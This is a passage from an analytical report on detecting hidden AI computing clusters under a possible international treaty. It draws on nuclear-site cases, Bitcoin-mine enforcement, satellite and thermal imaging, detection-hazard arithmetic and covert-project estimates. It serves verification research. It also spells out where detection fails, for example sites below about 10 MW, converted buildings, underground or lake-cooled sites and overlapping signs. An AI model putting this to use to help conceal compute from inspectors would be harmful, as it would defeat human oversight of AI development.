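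Estimates of the whole Bitcoin network's power use in early 2022 range from about 10 to 15 GW. China's share, mined in hidden sites, would then have been 2 to 3 GW, as much as 15 to 23 reference facilities use. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China's share of mining had recovered to about 14% by one industry estimate and 15–20% by another. Part of the evidence was that the machine maker Canaan earned 30% of its 2024 revenue in China, up from about 3% in 2022.

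These figures show that foreigners could not tell how much mining was going on, let alone where, but they do not establish that the mines were hidden from Chinese officials. Reuters described miners using surplus electricity in Xinjiang, in the far west, and a local government or power company may have known about such customers and tolerated them.

Utilities and police have had more success where the miners were stealing power. Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the national utility had found 13,827 premises mining with stolen electricity since 2020, at a cost of 4.6 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. A utility can find theft by comparing the electricity that flows into a neighbourhood with the total on its customers' meters. A large gap means someone is bypassing a meter. Bloomberg reported that the search teams also flew drones with heat sensors over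 shops and houses, and that neighbours sometimes alerted the authorities to strange noises.

Most of these mines were tiny. The loss averaged about 330,000 ringgit per premises. At an assumed price of 0.5 ringgit per kWh, that is 660,000 kWh, or a load of 75 kW for a year. This is less than a thousandth of the reference facility's load, but nearly four times the load of one 16-accelerator node in the distributed network that Rahman describes.

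Kuwait found cryptocurrency mines through unusually high household electricity use. In 2025 the authorities investigated about 100 homes in the Wafra area, some of which used up to 20 times as much electricity as a normal house. Consumption in the area fell by 55% after the raids, according to the electricity ministry, which is good evidence that mining had caused most of the excess load.

Iran licenses some cryptocurrency mines and has repeatedly shut others down during power shortages. Its state power company has paid rewards to people who report illegal mines, a small-scale version of the whistleblower payments proposed for AI treaties. The rewards have not ended illegal mining. In May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85% of the mining in Iran was unlicensed.

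In all three countries, the utility was losing money or struggling to meet demand, and it had the records needed to find the cause. A hidden AI cluster that paid for its power would cause no unexplained loss, and the utility could keep the large bill secret. But a 130 MW site running on stolen power would stand out far more than a house full of mining machines.

### Time and type of evidence

Outsiders found the nuclear sites between six months and 17 years after construction began. If the reference facility had stayed hidden for as long as the second Yongbyon plant, the first Yongbyon hall or Natanz, outsiders would have found it before or around the time it opened. If it had stayed hidden for as long as Tarmiya, Al Kibar or Fordow, they would have found it while it was running or as it closed. American intelligence first suspected Kangson after nine years, which is longer than the reference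 facility's seven years of building and running.

This comparison is rough because centrifuge plants can take years to fill with equipment after the building is finished, which gives observers more time before operation than an AI cluster would. Kangson's annex, for example, looked complete from outside in April 2024 but apparently did not start enriching until January 2026.

No public account attributes the first discovery of a nuclear site to an operational trace. The breakthrough came from people for Tarmiya and Natanz, from photographs for Al Kibar, and from North Korea itself for the first Yongbyon hall. Analysts used heat, traffic and housing as evidence about Kangson only after its name had leaked. But the reason for the American suspicion in 2010 is still secret and may have included an operational sign. Outside the nuclear cases, utilities have found thousands of Bitcoin mines through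 their electricity use.

Evidence from inside a building usually settled what it was for. American analysts studied Al Kibar from above for about two years without determining its purpose, then did so soon after they received photographs from inside. An AI cluster could be harder to confirm this way, because a photograph of server racks would not show whether they trained a secret model or stored a bank's records.

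### The sites missing from the table

The table, like Grimes's list of exposed secrets, includes only cases that were discovered, so it makes hidden sites look easier to find than they are.

Studying only the sites that were found can make secrecy seem shorter-lived than it is. Suppose that 50 hidden sites resemble known designs and each has a 20% chance of being found in any year it remains hidden, while another 50 each have a 1% chance. After 15 years, observers would have found 48 of the easy sites (1 − 0.8^15 = 96%) and seven of the hard ones (1 − 0.99^15 = 14%). Half of those 55 sites would have been found within about three years, so a researcher studying only them might conclude that secrecy rarely lasts, even though 45 of the 100 sites would still be hidden.

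North Korea almost certainly has sites that nobody has publicly identified. Heinonen reasons that the country must have installed the centrifuges it received from Pakistan in the late 1990s somewhere other than Yongbyon, where IAEA inspectors were present, or Kangson, which did not yet exist. That site has not been publicly identified in more than 25 years. The Diplomat reported in 2018 that American military intelligence had detected a third covert enrichment site, which may be the same one. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that four enrichment facilities were running. Lewis and Lair list five halls at two locations, so the minister might have been including an unknown site or only counting buildings differently.

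The table's public dates also make discovery look slower than it was, because a government can know about a site for years before saying so, as the United States did with Kangson. Governments protect their sources, so their accounts of how they found a site may be false. These errors partly offset the effect of the sites missing from the table, but nobody can say by how much. The Greenbrier bunker, for example, stayed secret for three decades and would have been missing from any similar list drawn up before 1992.

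The bitcoin record has the same bias to a lesser degree. Malaysia counted only the miners it caught stealing electricity, so its figures are little help in estimating how many paid their bills. China's figures are more informative because mining pools could estimate the country's total mining without locating any sites. A similar estimate might be possible for AI if accelerator makers published their sales, because subtracting the chips at known sites from the chips sold would give an upper limit on hidden capacity.

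### How an AI cluster differs

A large AI cluster needs far more power than a centrifuge plant. Modern plants use about 50 kWh per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment effort. If North Korea's centrifuges need five times as much, the main hall at Kangson would draw about 0.45 MW, and the reference facility would draw nearly 300 times that. The snow-free roof that drew attention to Kangson was therefore caused by a very small load. Based on heat and electricity alone, a cluster should be much easier to notice.

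A secret AI cluster would be harder to tell apart from legitimate sites than a secret centrifuge hall. A country has few reasons to build a centrifuge hall, so an undeclared one is suspicious. Data centres are common, and a secret cluster could look like any other. Nuclear work also leaves physical evidence. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at undeclared places in Iran, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking the government to explain them in 2024. An AI cluster leaves no such residue, so if its owner removed the servers before inspectors arrived, they would find only an empty building with a large power supply.

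Equipment supplies should be easier to trace for a hidden AI cluster than for a centrifuge plant. North Korea can make its own replacement centrifuges, and Heinonen thought this was Kangson's purpose. Few countries can make advanced accelerators, so most owners of a hidden cluster would depend on foreign suppliers or smugglers.

Intelligence agencies have also searched for secret nuclear plants since the 1940s, helped by large budgets, a treaty that requires declarations and an agency that checks them. No comparable effort yet exists for hidden AI clusters. The delays in the table reflect that search, and with less effort, finding a site from the same traces would take longer.

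## What can satellites see during construction and afterwards?

Satellites have photographed several AI data centres from bare ground to finished campus and continue to photograph them after construction ends. The later pictures contain much less information, because an ordinary photograph of a finished site shows only a roof, a car park and whatever equipment stands outdoors.

### From cleared land to cooling towers

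The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* divides construction into eight stages that an analyst can follow from above: land clearing, layout of the main hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, outdoor cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. The early stages change so much ground that they can be spotted in free images with 10 m pixels. Epoch AI dates the start of a project from the first clearing and can get a low-resolution image about every three days for the American sites it tracks.

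Pictures taken before the roof goes on can also show how the builders have prepared the floor for rows of racks, which gives an early idea of capacity. An observer who learns of the site after that depends on a satellite having photographed it at the right time, as one did at Kangson in 2002.

Analysts can identify the building from equipment that arrives near the end of construction, and all three of Epoch AI's signs are recognisable from above. Cooling units look like boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Generators are narrower boxes without fans, in a regular row along a wall. An American substation is usually an open grey slab with transformers and cables, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it is often inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists says that a large hall with only lorries and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse.

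Epoch AI used these signs to find Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. After reading that Amazon had sites there, its analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon data centre in Indiana. This was far easier than searching a whole country for an unfamiliar building, because the analysts knew which county to search and had a known design to match.

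Some sites skip the early stages of construction. xAI put Colossus into a former appliance factory in Memphis, so the main building already existed. An observer could rely only on the new substations, gas turbines and cooling units.

### Counting fans

Cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group often has little other information about a site's power. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how a cooling unit's capacity depends on the number and diameter of its fans and on its floor space. Its estimate is then:

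IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Analysts need pixels of 30 cm or less to count the fans on each unit.

At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in the building's permit converts to 212 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole data centre has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, about twice the capacity of the reference facility. At 30 MW per tower, the reference facility would need five or six such towers.

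Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its cooling model's estimate was almost exact in both. Where it had some other figure to compare, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was 77% to 118% of that figure. Product specifications suggest that a unit could remove twice or half as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how its operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for 130 MW means a range of 93 to 182 MW. Epoch AI tuned the model on the same data it uses to check it, so errors at new sites could be larger. Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater for evaporative cooling towers and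 got 1.5 GW, about four times its current estimate for the first building.

### Checking what owners claim

The Federation's study compared satellite images with company statements for two sites. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows only storage units and two fenced yards, which could have belonged to almost any construction project. An image taken the day before the announcement shows a marked perimeter and disturbed ground, so Khazna was right that work had begun.

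In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and part of the hall still had no steel in August. Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the first phase. According to the study, the company may mean something narrower by "steel structures", but that would hardly explain a gap of at least four months. These images are good evidence that the owner of a site nearly as large as the reference facility cannot easily misstate progress once observers know where to look.

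At Colossus, the second site, the Memphis utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation was about the size of the larger one, so the study's estimate for it was also 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement. Counting cooling units gave a much less precise estimate of 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, which had a published capacity of 300 MW.

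Images also exposed a breach of the rules. Memphis had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from that October shows 12. The photographers already knew the address and the permitted number, which an observer looking for an undeclared site would not know.

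### How much the search has found

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media. The 46% estimate mentioned earlier, with its interval of 30% to 79%, is for 3 December 2026, so this small research group roughly tripled its coverage in a year. But most of its leads are public, and the owner of a secret site would supply none. Epoch AI's other main sources, air-quality and building permits, would probably be missing too.

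The analysts occasionally find a site by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they discovered new data centres belonging to AWS and Microsoft. Their method works poorly on the standard AWS building, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

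Searching without leads is expensive for anyone who has to buy the satellite images. The Federation gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, imaging all of North Korea once would cost about $1.8 million and all of China about $144 million, and the cheapest images may be too coarse to count fans. Governments with their own satellites don't have to buy images, but they still have to examine every building. The Federation doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres this way, because the buildings may look too generic, and it says automatic detection is still mostly an idea.

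### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident. They write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, citing a program for recognising data centres that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

These results show little about where detection stops. They include no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Missing all four small sites is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a program that finds up to 53% of such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 MW. The true success rate for those sites could be as low as 74% if there were ten, or 97% if there were a hundred.

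They also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. That error rate would matter as much in a wide search of images as in a wide search of vehicle records. The disagreement with the Federation arises largely because recognising a data centre in a picture of one is much easier than picking one out among all the buildings in a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten then estimate how well satellites, aircraft and electricity records would reveal facilities of four sizes. Their estimates for an open site assume that the owner does nothing to hide it.

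| H100-equivalents | Load | Cooling equipment outside | Open site | Concealed site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers | All three methods work | Each works in part |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Satellites and aircraft work, electricity records in part | None works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and hotels | Satellites fail, the other two work in part | None works |
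| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | None works | None works |

Cooling makes a site with 10,000 H100s easier to spot than one with 1,000. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and 10,000 H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 m². Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of big towers beside a small building is unusual. But that 3% is still more than 100,000 buildings, so the size of the towers is a better sign than their presence.

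A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that look like those of a supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with the same type of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

More computing will fit within the 10 MW limit as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. After five years at that rate, a 10 MW site could run about 105,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the reference facility. Recent progress looks slower. The reference facility needs 1.28 kW per H100-equivalent, while Stargate Abilene, whose chips launched 21 months later, needs 0.81 kW. That is a gain of about 1.3 times a year, at which a 10 MW site could run about 37,000 H100-equivalents after five years.

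Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, enough for ten reference facilities. They suggest this as a rough ceiling on hidden chips, but it holds only if the known owners are hiding none. An owner who bought chips openly could still keep some in an undisclosed building, and at that time Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips.

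They acknowledge that their evidence is thin. The 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of open research, and they say that concealment needs more study and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones. Their ratings for concealed sites are therefore judgements rather than measurements. Satellites should find the reference facility if its owner makes no effort to hide it, but might not otherwise.

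### A running site in infrared

Ordinary photographs seldom show whether a finished building is in use. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and install racks. It chooses a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing. So even at declared sites, the starting date is often inferred from construction progress. The Federation treats parked cars only as a sign that staff are probably present, and the vehicle records described earlier show little more than that.

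A thermal camera can detect operation more directly, because it records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. The main limit used to be resolution. The free thermal images from NASA's and the US Geological Survey's Landsat satellites have pixels 100 m across. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has 3.5 m pixels. A 37,000 m² roof covers about four Landsat pixels but about 3,000 HotSat-2 pixels, enough to distinguish one group of chillers from another.

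SatVu (2025) published an image at this resolution of a bitcoin mining site in Rockdale, Texas. Working chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out by their heat, so a viewer can tell which parts of the site are active. SatVu sells such images, and its announcement includes no temperatures, load estimate or check against the operator's records. It calls the view near real time, but SatVu released the image before launching HotSat-2, so the picture presumably came from its first satellite, whose camera failed in December 2023.

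Turning such an image into megawatts is difficult because only a small part of the heat leaves as radiation. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, a surface radiates about 5.4 W more per square metre for each degree it warms. If the reference facility's roof covered 37,000 m² and were 5 °C warmer than its neighbours, the extra radiation would be:

5.4 W × 5 × 37,000 = 1.0 MW

That is less than 1% of the site's 130 MW. Most of the rest leaves as warm air from fans or water vapour from cooling towers, and both spread with the wind. Sunshine can easily warm a dark roof by more than 5 °C, so images taken at night are more reliable. The bare roof at Kangson had the same limitation, since it indicated warmth inside but not how much.

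An analyst could get a better estimate by combining a sharp ordinary photograph with a thermal image. The photograph shows the number of cooling units and the capacity of each, and the thermal image shows which are running. If four of the reference facility's six towers were warm, the load would probably be no more than about 120 MW. It could be much less if the fans were running slowly, which neither image would show.

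Even a sharper version of the Rockdale picture would not show whether the site held Bitcoin machines or AI accelerators, because both turn electricity into heat and their chillers look alike. Repeated images might help a little, since Texan miners often switch off for a few hours when electricity is expensive, while the owner of an AI cluster has more reason to keep it running. But many mines elsewhere also run all day.

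### Underground and under water

Heat spreads only about 25 to 30 m through solid rock in five years, so the hillside above a cluster buried 50 m down would not look warmer at any point in the reference facility's life. The 130 MW of heat would have to leave through openings. If air carried it out 15 °C warmer than it went in, the site would need about 7,000 m³ of air a second. At 10 m a second, that means some 700 m² of outlets and the same area of inlets, which an observer could look for in both ordinary and thermal images.

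Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibration from underground fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspected site rather than to search for one, because someone has to place them nearby. They also note that an owner could dampen the vibration.

Water hides heat better than air does, but how well depends on the area of the lake or the flow of the river. If the reference facility released all its heat into a 1 km² lake, the surface would warm by roughly 3 °C, which even Landsat could detect. The surface of a 10 km² lake would warm by about 0.3 °C, as would a river carrying 100 m³ a second once the flow had mixed. The reactor outflow at Yongbyon was conspicuous partly because it melted ice in cold weather.

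*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that undersea clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the reference facility, are technically feasible only under demanding conditions. Thermal images would probably reveal a running cluster only in very shallow or calm water. Satellites would be much more likely to detect construction, which requires a large ship operation at sea, and they might also detect later maintenance.

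By contrast, clusters underground or in ordinary industrial buildings may be easier to detect once they are running, but their construction attracts less attention. A converted industrial building has the smallest signature of all during construction. This comparison is the paper's judgement, and there was no hidden site of any of the three types to test it on.

### A building site in Beijing

Satellite images can show a lot about a construction site without settling what it is for. In January 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported on images of a 1,500-acre (6 km²) site south-west of Beijing where work seemed to have started in mid-2024. According to Taiwan News, American intelligence officials think that deep holes there will hold bunkers to protect Chinese leaders in a war. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, saw several "possible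 underground facilities" linked by possible passageways, but said that a full assessment needed more information.

Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports that a former American intelligence official told the newspaper the site would replace an older command centre in the Western Hills. Signs at the site banned photography and drones, but observers had seen no military presence. In *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN quotes the Taiwanese researcher Hsu Yen-chi, who thought the site was too large for a standard military camp and was either an administrative complex or a training centre.

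*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* proposes that the complex could hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. This is the personal opinion of Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He argues that the military purpose would justify heavy security, that the site has room to expand, and that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. But he says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review.

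His arguments show at most that the site could hold a cluster. A command centre would need the same guards and excavation, so these signs have a likelihood ratio close to one and should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the site holds a cluster. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish data centres from other works.

The size of the site is weak evidence as well. Webster compares the site's 1,500 acres with 92 acres for Meta's campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is the floor area that Meta first announced. The land Meta acquired there covers more than 2,000 acres. A reference facility with 37,000 m² of floor would take up less than 1% of the Beijing site, and thousands of other places have enough room for one.

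The lack of evidence weakens Webster's hypothesis more than he allows. He argues that it is uninformative because a government would hide a secret programme, but some evidence is hard to hide. The site would need at least 130 MW of electricity and would have to release that much heat through towers, vents or water. Releasing it into the lake might not hide it, because a small lake would warm noticeably and might stay free of ice in winter. A command centre also needs generators and cooling, but probably far less of both, so power lines and cooling equipment on the scale of Omaha's would be the first good reason to suspect a large computing facility.

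## Is operation or construction the better ground for detection?

An agency searching for hidden clusters has limited analysts, satellite passes and informants. It can use them to watch new building sites or to examine finished buildings whose purpose is unclear. The table compares the construction and operation phases for the reference facility.

| Comparison | Two years of building | Five years of running | Better ground |
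|---|---|---|---|
| Size of trace | Large: 1,100–1,400 builders at peak, up to 2,800 trips a day and 100,000 accelerators arriving | Small at the gate: about 190 staff and a few hundred trips a day. Large in power and heat: 130 MW | Construction, except for power and heat |
| Duration | Short: each stage lasts a few months, though archived images remain | Long: the same traces recur for years, so an observer can check again | Operation |
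| Distinctiveness | Moderate: cooling units, generators and a substation together suggest a data centre, but they appear late | Low from outside: a bitcoin mine has similar power use and few staff. High from inside: technicians see the chips | Construction for satellites, operation for insiders |
| Ease of disguise | Easy in an existing building, hard on open ground | Easy for staff and traffic, hard for 130 MW of heat | Operation, by a little |
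| Timeliness | Early: the cluster has not trained anything yet | Late: the first model may be ready within weeks | Construction |

Buying the chips counts as construction, although most of the evidence for it is in sellers' records. The owner has to obtain 100,000 accelerators before the site opens and perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 a year afterwards. An investigator who tracks chip sales therefore also has the most to find before the site starts running.

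### The chance of discovery in each phase

How much these differences matter depends on the detection hazard, the yearly rate at which outsiders find sites that are still hidden. Call it hc during Tc years of construction and ho during To years of operation. The chance that someone finds the site by the end is:

1 − exp(−(hc × Tc + ho × To))

This has the same form as Grimes's formula for leaks, but the hazards here cover every route to discovery, including satellites and suppliers. Nobody has measured either hazard, so the values used here, 0.3 a year during two years of building and 0.05 a year during five years of running, are invented to show how the formula works.

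- **Construction alone:** 1 − exp(−0.3 × 2) = 45%
- **Operation, for a site that survived construction:** 1 − exp(−0.05 × 5) = 22%
- **Both phases:** 1 − exp(−0.85) = 57%

Operation lasts two and a half times as long as construction but raises the total probability of detection by only 12 percentage points. The hazard during operation would have to be 0.12 a year for the two phases to contribute equally to the exponent. Other assumptions give a different balance.

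| Situation | hc | ho | Found during construction | Found during operation, if still hidden | Found by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 0.3 | 0.05 | 45% | 22% | 57% |
| Owner converts an existing building | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| Agency watches finished buildings closely | 0.3 | 0.2 | 45% | 63% | 80% |
| Search begins after the site opens | 0 | 0.05 | 0% | 22% | 22% |

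The last row could easily apply to an international agreement, because some hidden sites might already be running when governments sign it. Analysts could still find some evidence of construction in archived images, as they did for Kangson, but they would first need a reason to look at that particular building.

The formula also assumes that all sites are equally hard to find. If half of them had hazards of 0.55 during construction and 0.09 during operation, and the other half 0.05 and 0.01, the averages would still be 0.3 and 0.05, but most of the easy sites would be discovered during construction. Of the sites that survived to open, 73% would be hard ones, and outsiders would find only 13% of the survivors during operation, not 22%. Owners who manage to hide a building site are probably also better than average at hiding a running one, so the formula is likely to overstate the chance that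 a late search succeeds.

### Three hundred false leads

The hazard formula gives only the chance of finding a site that exists. An agency also has to deal with ordinary buildings that look suspicious. Suppose a country has 30,000 buildings that could hold a large cluster, one of them does, and some sign appears at 90% of hidden clusters and 1% of other buildings. Checking all 30,000 for the sign would produce about 300 false leads and at most one true one, so the chance that any given lead was the cluster would be 0.9 / 300.9, or 0.3%.

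Requiring further signs with the same error rates would shorten the list quickly, if the signs were independent.

| Signs required | False leads | Chance that the cluster shows them all | Chance that a matching building is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 90% | 0.3% |
| Two | 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Three | 0.03 | 73% | 96% |

If one team needs a week to check each lead, 300 leads would keep it busy for about six years, longer than the reference facility would run. Three leads would take three weeks. But getting the shorter list means requiring three signs instead of one, which raises the chance of missing the cluster from 10% to 27%.

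Construction has an advantage regardless of the size of its traces, because far fewer buildings are under construction at any moment than are standing. If the 30,000 buildings last 50 years each and take two years to build, about 1,200 of them are under construction at once. The same sign would then produce 12 false leads, and each lead would have a 7% chance of being the cluster. A second independent sign would raise that chance to 87%, compared with 21% for two signs in a search of finished buildings.

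That advantage disappears if the owner converts an existing building. The agency could add conversions to its list by looking for large new power connections, but then it would depend on records that a government can withhold.

### Do staff, traffic and deliveries count separately?

The 21% figure is correct only if the second sign is as rare among the 300 false leads as it is among all buildings. Staff and traffic don't meet this condition, because about 130 of the 146 weekday vehicles at the reference facility belong to staff, so nearly every building with the same number of workers will have similar traffic. If half of the 300 false leads showed the second sign, 150 would remain, and the chance that a lead was the cluster would rise from 0.3% to at most 0.6%.

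Other pairs of signs overlap less. The judgements in the last column are rough, because no published test has measured these overlaps.

| Pair of signs | What links them | What the second sign adds |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers and gate traffic | The same people produce both | Almost nothing |
| Staff numbers and food or waste lorries | Both grow with the number of people on site | Little |
| Staff numbers and orders for replacement accelerators | Both grow with the cluster, but few employers of 190 people buy accelerators | A lot |
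| Electricity use and waste heat | The heat comes from the electricity | Little, unless the site generates its own power |
| Accelerator orders and specialist cooling services | Most data centres with the newest AI servers need both | Little, unless the buyer has no known data centre |
| Electricity use and an insider's account | A government can suppress both, but otherwise they are separate | A lot |

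Staff and traffic are close to a single piece of evidence. Deliveries are separate evidence only if the observer knows what is in the boxes, because a count of lorries mostly measures the size of the site, which staff and traffic already indicate.

An ordinary data centre shows nearly all the same signs as a secret one, so combining signs can establish that a building is probably a data centre but not that it is a secret one. A treaty requiring owners to declare their data centres would help, because the agency could exclude the declared sites. Accelerator orders and cooling contracts at any other address would then have few innocent explanations.

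### Evidence that arrives after the model

Operational evidence has a further weakness, because a cluster can do a lot of work before anyone has collected enough of it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at most. In training it typically achieves perhaps 35% of that, even when it is busy all the time. In 90 days the reference facility could therefore perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 seconds = 2.7 × 10^26 operations

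At that rate, it would match the estimated training compute of well-known models in days or weeks.

| Training run | Operations | Days at the reference facility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 |
| A run of 10^26 | 10^26 | 33 |
| A 90-day run | 2.7 × 10^26 | 90 |

Few operational traces would give a clear answer within 90 days. The electricity company could see the load at once, and a thermal image could show working chillers on the first clear night if someone had already planned to photograph the building. Vehicle records might take a month to show a working routine. Orders for replacement accelerators might not begin for two years if the owner started with a 7% reserve. At the illustrative hazard of 0.05 a year, outsiders would have a 1.2% chance of discovering the site in its first 90 days.

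Construction evidence would come much earlier. In the illustrative case, outsiders who found a site during construction would do so about 11 months after work started, on average, leaving 13 months to negotiate, inspect or threaten before the site opened.

Late evidence still has value because a cluster can be used for many runs. Over five years, the reference facility could perform about 20 runs of 90 days. If an inspection closed it after the first year, the owner would lose four-fifths of that computing. How much the first year matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Discovery after a year would be far too late if a single model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous, but it might be soon enough if the danger comes from years of secret research.

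The prospect of discovery can also deter an owner from building the site. Suppose the owner would gain G from a finished training run and lose C if discovered, and let p be the chance of discovery. If discovery always came before the run, the owner would gain G with probability 1 − p and lose C with probability p. Cheating would then stop being worthwhile when

C > G × (1 − p) / p

At p = 45%, the chance of discovery during construction, the penalty would need to be more than 1.2 times the gain. If discovery came only afterwards, the owner would keep the gain and might then face the penalty, so the penalty C would need to exceed G / p, where G is the gain. At p = 22%, that is more than 4.5 times the gain. These calculations assume that the owner knows the odds and can measure the gain and the loss on one scale. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might not accept that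 assumption.

### How much hidden computing Plan A expects

The most detailed public estimate of a covert project's size comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario Plan A because they recommend it rather than predict it.

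One of its supplements, *Covert AI Projects*, estimates how much computing a government could hide. According to a reader who quoted it in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up post, the supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, and that the United States enforces the plan competently. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is about 0.5%, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

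That is 15 times the capacity of the reference facility and more than the 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of 0.81 kW per H100-equivalent, it would need about 1.2 GW. Chips will be more efficient by the time such an agreement could start. If efficiency improved 1.3-fold each year for four years, the same capacity would need roughly 430 MW, still more than three times the reference facility's load.

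The 1.5 million estimate counts diversion that leaves no *unambiguous* evidence, so the United States might have strong suspicions about some of the missing chips. An author noted in the same discussion that it also leaves out the chance of later detection. It describes what a government might manage to set aside, and outsiders would still have years to look for the chips once they were running.

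The paper is fairly optimistic about that later search. It concludes that outsiders would very likely detect a covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents even without new technology, although with less confidence than it has in what better verification could achieve by 2040. The formula gives one reason to agree. If the owner split 1.5 million H100-equivalents among 15 sites, each with an independent detection hazard of 0.05 a year, outsiders would have a 53% chance of finding at least one site in the first year and a more than 99% chance over ten years. One discovery would not reveal the other 14 sites, but it would prove that the government was cheating.

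The team presents the figures as uncertain. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". He thinks further effort could improve the analysis considerably. One of his open questions is whether governments or private groups could do something soon that would make covert projects much less viable.

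### How long a covert project would need

Plan A can tolerate evidence that arrives slowly because it predicts that a small covert project will progress slowly. Larsen's best guess is that cutting the computing available for AI research by a factor of ten makes progress six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8) during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems speed up their own development.

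In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that a government which hid 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. Alexander contributed some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself. The agreement therefore needs to achieve its aims within about a decade. On this view, an operational trace that takes three years to interpret is still useful.

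The conclusion depends heavily on how much covert researchers can learn from others. Plan A makes AI research public, so a hidden project would have the same published methods as everyone else and would lack only chips. If a public discovery greatly reduced the compute needed for training, ten years could shrink to a few, and evidence that accumulates slowly would lose most of its value. Larsen attributes most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure to uncertainty about the current rate of software progress.

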